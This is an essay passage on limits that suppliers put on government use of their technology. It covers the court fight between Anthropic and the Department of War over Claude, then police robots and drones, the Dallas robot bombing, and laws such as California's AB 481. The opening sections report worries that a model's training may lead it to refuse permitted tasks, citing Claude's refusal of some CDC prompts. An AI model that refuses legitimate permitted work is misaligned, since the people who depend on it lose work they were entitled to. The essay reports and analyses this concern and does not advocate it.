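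The Department also needs to know that its tools will work. A commander who has built an operation around Claude cannot replace it partway through, and people may die if the model refuses a task. Nobody can fully predict what a model's training will lead it to refuse. The Department could cite Claude's refusal of some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025. Emil Michael, the official who led the negotiations, also said that Anthropic's leaders had suggested in December that the Department would have to call the company for permission to make an exception to one of the company's limits, and that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that a supplier creates uncertainty whenever it reserves control over lawful military uses of a system that a mission depends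 on.

Anthropic answered that it wanted only two limits, stated in advance, and no part in military decisions. Amodei told the Department that the company had no objection to the operation, and offered to help the Department move to another supplier. The disease agency had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. The company also could not enforce its terms by technical means, because it had no access to the models once they were on the Pentagon's systems. Its lawyer told the appeals judges that the government could decline to buy Claude if it did not meet the government's needs, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

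The argument from elected control is a good reason for the Department to buy from someone else, but a weaker one for cutting Anthropic off from the military work of the Department's contractors. Like General Gough at the Curragh, Anthropic wanted written limits on what the government could later require. But Gough was an officer with a duty to obey, and his brigade was hard to replace. Anthropic is a software company outside the chain of command, and Hegseth told it that he had many other suppliers.

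The worry about reliability is reasonable, but removing the two limits from the contract would not have resolved it, because a model's training may still lead it to refuse uses that the contract allows. This also applies to other companies' models, and the government conceded in the California case that Claude was inherently no riskier than any other "black box" AI model.

### Two courts

On 26 March the California court temporarily blocked the designation before it, but on 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other one. The D.C. Circuit judges weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in how the Department obtains AI "during an active military conflict", as quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

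On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims in California. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising it, and had denied the company a fair chance to respond beforehand. The law in her case concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system, and she found no evidence that Anthropic was one. Hegseth had threatened to declare the company essential to national security a few days before he called it a danger. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the designation, Michael told Amodei in an email about the contract, "I think we are very close here." Lin accepted that the Department could choose any supplier it liked.

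On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the Department. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026), the law in that case covers risks from "any person", not only adversaries. The majority held that Claude's training could constrain military operations even though Anthropic had no access to the model after delivery. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the judges thought it was reasonable to fear a refusal during active operations, and that it did not matter whether the developer meant harm. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought this law also required malicious intent.

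Both rulings can stand because they apply different laws, but they give conflicting accounts of why the government acted. Lin concluded that the government wanted to make an example of a critic, while the D.C. Circuit concluded that it excluded Anthropic for rejecting a contract term the Department considered essential.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the company argued that the majority had turned a law aimed at hostile foreigners into one that could apply to every government contractor. Foretek (2026), in *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*, reports that Leon Panetta, a former CIA director, was among those who urged the court to agree. On 18 November, the government opposed a rehearing. Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The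 D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018.

If the September ruling stands, a supplier that refuses a term the Department considers essential may lose its role in other companies' defence work as well as its own contract. The UN Principles protect police officers who properly refuse to use force, but they do not protect a company that refuses to supply the means of using it.

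The penalty matters because a government usually needs only one willing supplier. Suppose five companies could provide a system for controlling armed drones, and each independently has a 50% chance of refusing. The chance that all five refuse is about 3%. If fear of exclusion lowers each company's chance of refusing to 20%, the chance that all five refuse falls to about 0.03%.

A company that persuades a government to accept its limits may still not know whether the government follows them. Anthropic could not see the prompts the Department gave Claude, so it relied on the Department, or someone inside it, to reveal a breach.

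## Robots and drones in police work

The law of war lets a soldier kill an enemy who is asleep, running away or, like the man Orwell spared, holding up his trousers. Police officers, by contrast, may shoot only to meet a grave and immediate danger. In *Tennessee v. Garner* (1985), the US Supreme Court held that they may not shoot a fleeing suspect unless they have good reason to think he is dangerous. If they can arrest him instead, they must, so that a court can decide whether he is guilty.

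This difference rules out some machines that might be lawful in war. Heller would have people choose a lawful class of targets in advance and let the weapon find them. Police have no such class, because even a man who has just committed murder is not a lawful target if he is putting down his gun. Using a machine that shot people because they matched a description would therefore be unlawful in police work, even if it never misidentified anyone.

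Police abuse is also mostly routine and not ordered by superiors, so much of it would continue even if robots replaced officers at dangerous scenes. Officers would still have to handcuff suspects and drive them to the station, and could beat them on the way.

### Who drives and who fires

Most police robots and drones carry no weapon. North Dakota officers described how they use theirs in testimony included in the North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *2025 House Standing Committee Minutes*. Police in Bismarck fly drones to photograph accidents, search houses before officers enter, and watch armed people who have barricaded themselves inside. Casey Yunck, a county sergeant, had used one to look for missing people and to inspect a derailed train that was too dangerous to approach. New York's police send unarmed robot dogs to hostage negotiations and terrorism-related calls, according to Fox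 5 New York's *City Council bill would ban weaponized NYPD robot dogs*.

Some police departments send a drone to an emergency call before any officer arrives. Chula Vista, California, began doing this in 2018. A pilot at the station watches the video and tells officers what to expect. The officers decide whether to use force when they get there.

Patrol robots move with less human help. In 2021 Singapore tested one called Xavier, which looked for people smoking in prohibited areas and alerted a command centre. China's AnBot, unveiled in 2016, could patrol by itself, but a person had to trigger its electric-shock device by remote control. In late 2024, police in Wenzhou, China, patrolled with a ball-shaped robot whose maker said it could carry net launchers and tear gas.

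| Machine | Who controls its movement | Who decides on force |
|---|---|---|
| Bomb-disposal robot | An operator | The operator and his commander, if police attach a weapon |
| Drone sent to emergency calls | A pilot, often with software that flies the route | Officers who arrive later |
| Xavier | Software | Nobody, since it was unarmed |
| AnBot | Software, with people able to take over | A remote operator |

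A machine can move autonomously while a person still decides whether to use force. An operator who controls its weapon remotely can refuse to fire. An armed police robot of this kind is therefore less of a threat to individual refusal than a fully autonomous weapon, though its operator may know less about the scene than an officer who is there.

### A bomb in Dallas

On 7 July 2016 Micah Johnson, a 25-year-old Army reservist, shot and killed five police officers in Dallas during a protest against police brutality. Officers cornered him in a college building. Fox 5 Atlanta's *No charges against Dallas police for killing July 7 ambush sniper* reports that senior commanders agreed to kill him with explosives strapped to a remote-controlled robot. The Las Vegas Review-Journal (2018) reports that the robot carried a pound of C4 explosive and that no US police department had killed anyone this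 way before.

The police chief, David Brown, said he decided to use the robot because negotiations had failed and he wanted to end the threat. He later said his officers had improvised the plan in 15 or 20 minutes. The robot had no significant autonomy. Brown approved the killing, and his officers drove the robot and set off the charge.

On one view, using a robot to kill Johnson changed only the weapon. He had already killed five people and was still armed, and few people would have called it unlawful if a police marksman had shot him. Officers who went in to arrest him might have died.

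But the robot also meant that nobody had to go in. If the police could keep everyone out of Johnson's range, they could perhaps have waited, or sent the robot in with tear gas. Whether either would have been safe depends on where he could shoot and what he told the negotiators. KERA News' *Dallas Officers Who Killed July 7 Gunman Face No Charges* (2018) reports that the authorities withheld the ballistic reports and negotiation transcripts, so outsiders could not check.

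Formal oversight came more than a year later, when prosecutors took the case to a grand jury, as they do with every police shooting in Dallas. The jurors had to decide only whether anyone should stand trial, and they declined to bring charges. No elected body had considered whether police should put bombs on robots at all before Brown's officers had to decide in 20 minutes.

### How California's AB 481 works

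A California law, Assembly Bill 481 (AB 481), makes local police get an answer in advance. It took effect in January 2022 and covers "military equipment", which includes remotely piloted drones and ground robots as well as armoured vehicles. The procedure has four steps:

1. The police write a policy saying what each type of equipment is for and who may use it. They must post the draft online 30 days before a public hearing, according to the City of San Diego's *Assembly Bill (AB) 481*.
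2. The city council or other governing body votes on the policy in public. It may approve equipment only if no reasonable alternative would keep officers and civilians as safe, and if the policy protects the public's rights.
3. Each year the police report how they used the equipment, what it cost, what complaints they received and whether anyone broke the policy. The law firm Liebert Cassidy Whitmore lists these contents.
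4. The governing body reviews the report. If a type of equipment no longer meets the standards, it must withdraw approval or change the policy, under the text that the City of Marina (2021) reproduces.

Departments that already owned such equipment had until 1 May 2022 to seek approval. The California Attorney General's *Information Bulletin 2024-DLE-13* (2024) explains that state agencies need a policy but not a vote by a governing body or an annual report.

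AB 481 regulates types of equipment, so a council does not approve each use. If an officer misuses a robot, the council may not read about it until the following year, and then only if the police recorded it. AFSC (2025), a Quaker organisation that campaigns against police militarisation, found that some councils reviewed policies and reports seriously while others approved them without comment. It also accuses some departments of writing misleading reports. AFSC is a critic of the police, but its complaint about councils is plausible because a council can hold the vote the law requires without asking any questions.

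### One week in San Francisco

San Francisco's police already owned robots, so AB 481 required the department to write a policy for their use, and its draft included using them to kill people. The department said it had no plans to arm the robots with guns but wanted the option of sending one with explosives against a violent suspect.

San Francisco's elected legislature, the Board of Supervisors, approved the policy by eight votes to three on 29 November 2022. In the police department's *San Francisco Police Issue Statement Regarding the Use of Remote-Controlled Robots* (2022), police chief William Scott called lethal robots "a last resort option" at a time of growing mass violence. He had in mind a case like the one in Dallas, in which a gunman keeps killing and officers cannot reach him without being shot.

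In the week before the next vote, two supervisors led a rally of about a hundred opponents outside City Hall, and the story drew worldwide coverage. On 6 December the board barred police from using robots for deadly force. Associated Press' *San Francisco supervisors bar police robots from using deadly force for now* (2022) reports a unanimous vote, while the digital rights group EFF puts it at eight to three. One supervisor who changed his mind, Gordon Mar, said he had grown "increasingly uncomfortable" with the precedent for other cities, according to POLICE Magazine's *San Francisco Officials Change Mind, Prohibit Use of Deadly Force* (2022).

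AB 481 made the reversal possible by giving opponents a published text and a vote to influence. But the draft was also public before the first vote, and the board approved it. The publicity that followed seems to have changed the board's decision, and a small town with no local newspaper might not get any. The board also sent the question back to a committee and could still allow lethal robots later. For now, a San Francisco commander who improvised as Brown did would be breaking an explicit rule.

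### Bans on armed robots

Several American states banned armed police drones before many people worried about armed robots on the ground. DroneLife (2017) counted five states that banned weaponised drones in general and two more, Maine and Virginia, that barred police from using them. The weapons ban in the Maine Legislature's *An Act To Regulate Domestic Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Use* has no exceptions, but it covers only aircraft, so it would not have prohibited the use of a robot like the one in Dallas.

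By 2017, North Dakota had barred police drones from carrying lethal weapons, as DroneLife reported. The state's Legislative Assembly kept that ban and added rules for robots in *House Bill No. 1613* (2025), which passed both chambers with no votes against. A robot may use a lethal weapon only if a person controls it remotely and it cannot fire autonomously. The target must be a dangerous object, or someone who poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury in circumstances where an officer could lawfully kill them. The department must also have a policy naming who can authorise force.

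The law defines a robot as a machine that works at least partly autonomously, without real-time human control. Read literally, this definition may exclude a machine that a person drives throughout, like the one Dallas used. An earlier draft explicitly covered remotely operated robots. It would also have allowed police to use deadly force only when they had no reasonable alternative, and required them to report each use to the attorney general within 24 hours, but legislators dropped those requirements.

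California's legislature tried to enact a broader ban in 2024. Boston Dynamics, which makes robot dogs, sponsored the bill, and the Assembly passed it 71 to 0, according to the California Senate Committee on Public Safety's *AB 2681* (2024). In 2022 the company and several other robot makers had pledged not to weaponise their machines. Customers can get round this form of supplier refusal by fitting weapons themselves, which gave the company a reason to want a ban. But in *AB 2681 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) refused to sign the bill because police sometimes use remotely operated robots to deliver less-lethal force against armed, barricaded suspects.

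By contrast, the Massachusetts Legislature's *Bill H.5444* would let police arm a robot only to deal with explosives, to destroy property when someone's life is in imminent danger, or to test and train for those uses. It counts tear gas and rubber bullets as weapons. Because it makes no exception for force against a person, an officer who repeated the Dallas operation could go to prison. The House passed the bill 155 to 1, according to Mintz's *Massachusetts Advances Framework for Responsible Use of Robotics* (2026), but LegiScan's *MA H5444* (2026) still listed it in a Senate committee on 2 September, a month after the formal session was due to end.

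Police robots in New York City are already barred from carrying weapons, and CBS News' *NYC Council member wants to ban NYPD from attempting to arm robots* describes a bill to keep that ban in place. New York State's *Senate Bill S3049* would also stop police from using robots for surveillance.

| Place | Effect on police | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Maine | No armed drones | Law since 2015 |
| North Dakota | No lethal drones; lethal robots only under remote control | Drone ban in force by 2017; robot rule added in 2025 |
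| California | Would have banned armed robots | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| Massachusetts | Would ban weapons on robots except against explosives or property | In Senate committee, September 2026 |
| New York City | Would ban armed robots | In committee, May 2026 |
| New York State | Would ban armed robots and robot surveillance | In committee, January 2026 |

### What changes when the officer is somewhere else

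If a man with a kitchen knife walks towards an officer in a narrow hallway, the officer may be entitled to shoot him in self-defence. If the officer is instead operating a robot in the hallway from a van outside, the man can damage only the robot. As Yunck told the North Dakota legislators, police can replace a machine but not an officer. The operator may still use force to protect a hostage or a neighbour, but he cannot say that he feared for his own life.

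Applied strictly, the law should therefore allow fewer killings by robot than by officers in person. Police may wrongly judge a robot's shot by what an officer in the robot's place would have feared, even though the robot was sent so that no officer had to be there. North Dakota's law makes this mistake easier because its test is whether an officer could lawfully have used lethal force, and it doesn't specify where that hypothetical officer is.

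Nobody in these debates offers measurements of whether robots lead police to use more force or less. Jason Freedman, the police chief in Grand Forks, told North Dakota legislators that keeping officers at a distance makes them safer and makes needless escalation less likely. The ACLU, a civil liberties group, argues that distance makes force too easy, so police will overuse it. Both claims are conjectures, and both could be true. Suppose police in a city use force in 20 of its 100 stand-offs a year, and robots cut that to 12. If police with robots also use force in 10 other encounters where they would previously have kept talking, researchers who looked only at stand-offs would find a 40% fall, even though the total had risen from 20 to 22.

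A remote operator needs a camera to see, so police robots can also record what happens. Of the changes robots bring, recording has the closest measured evidence, which comes from trials of body-worn cameras. Those trials had mixed results, and the large one in Washington found no detectable effect on force. A robot's video might be more complete than an officer's, since the operator cannot switch off the camera and keep working. But outsiders need access to the video, and in Dallas they did not get access to much of the evidence. The Massachusetts bill would at least require police to report every use of an armed robot each quarter, for publication once a year.

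Robots may also leave fewer people to object, though this is conjecture. An officer's duty to intervene has little effect if he is nowhere near the person using force. But a department could let a supervisor and a lawyer watch the video and require both to agree before anyone fires. They would have more time to think than an officer in a hallway, though everyone would depend on the same camera. Milgram's laboratory findings about distance from the victim are only indirect evidence about police operators.

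Losing people who can object matters most when police face a crowd. In 2018 Israeli forces began dropping tear gas from drones on Palestinian protesters at the Gaza border. A few pilots can do this in place of a line of officers. The Massachusetts bill would ban police from using such drones. North Dakota's law on drones and robots would allow them if a person controlled the release of the gas.
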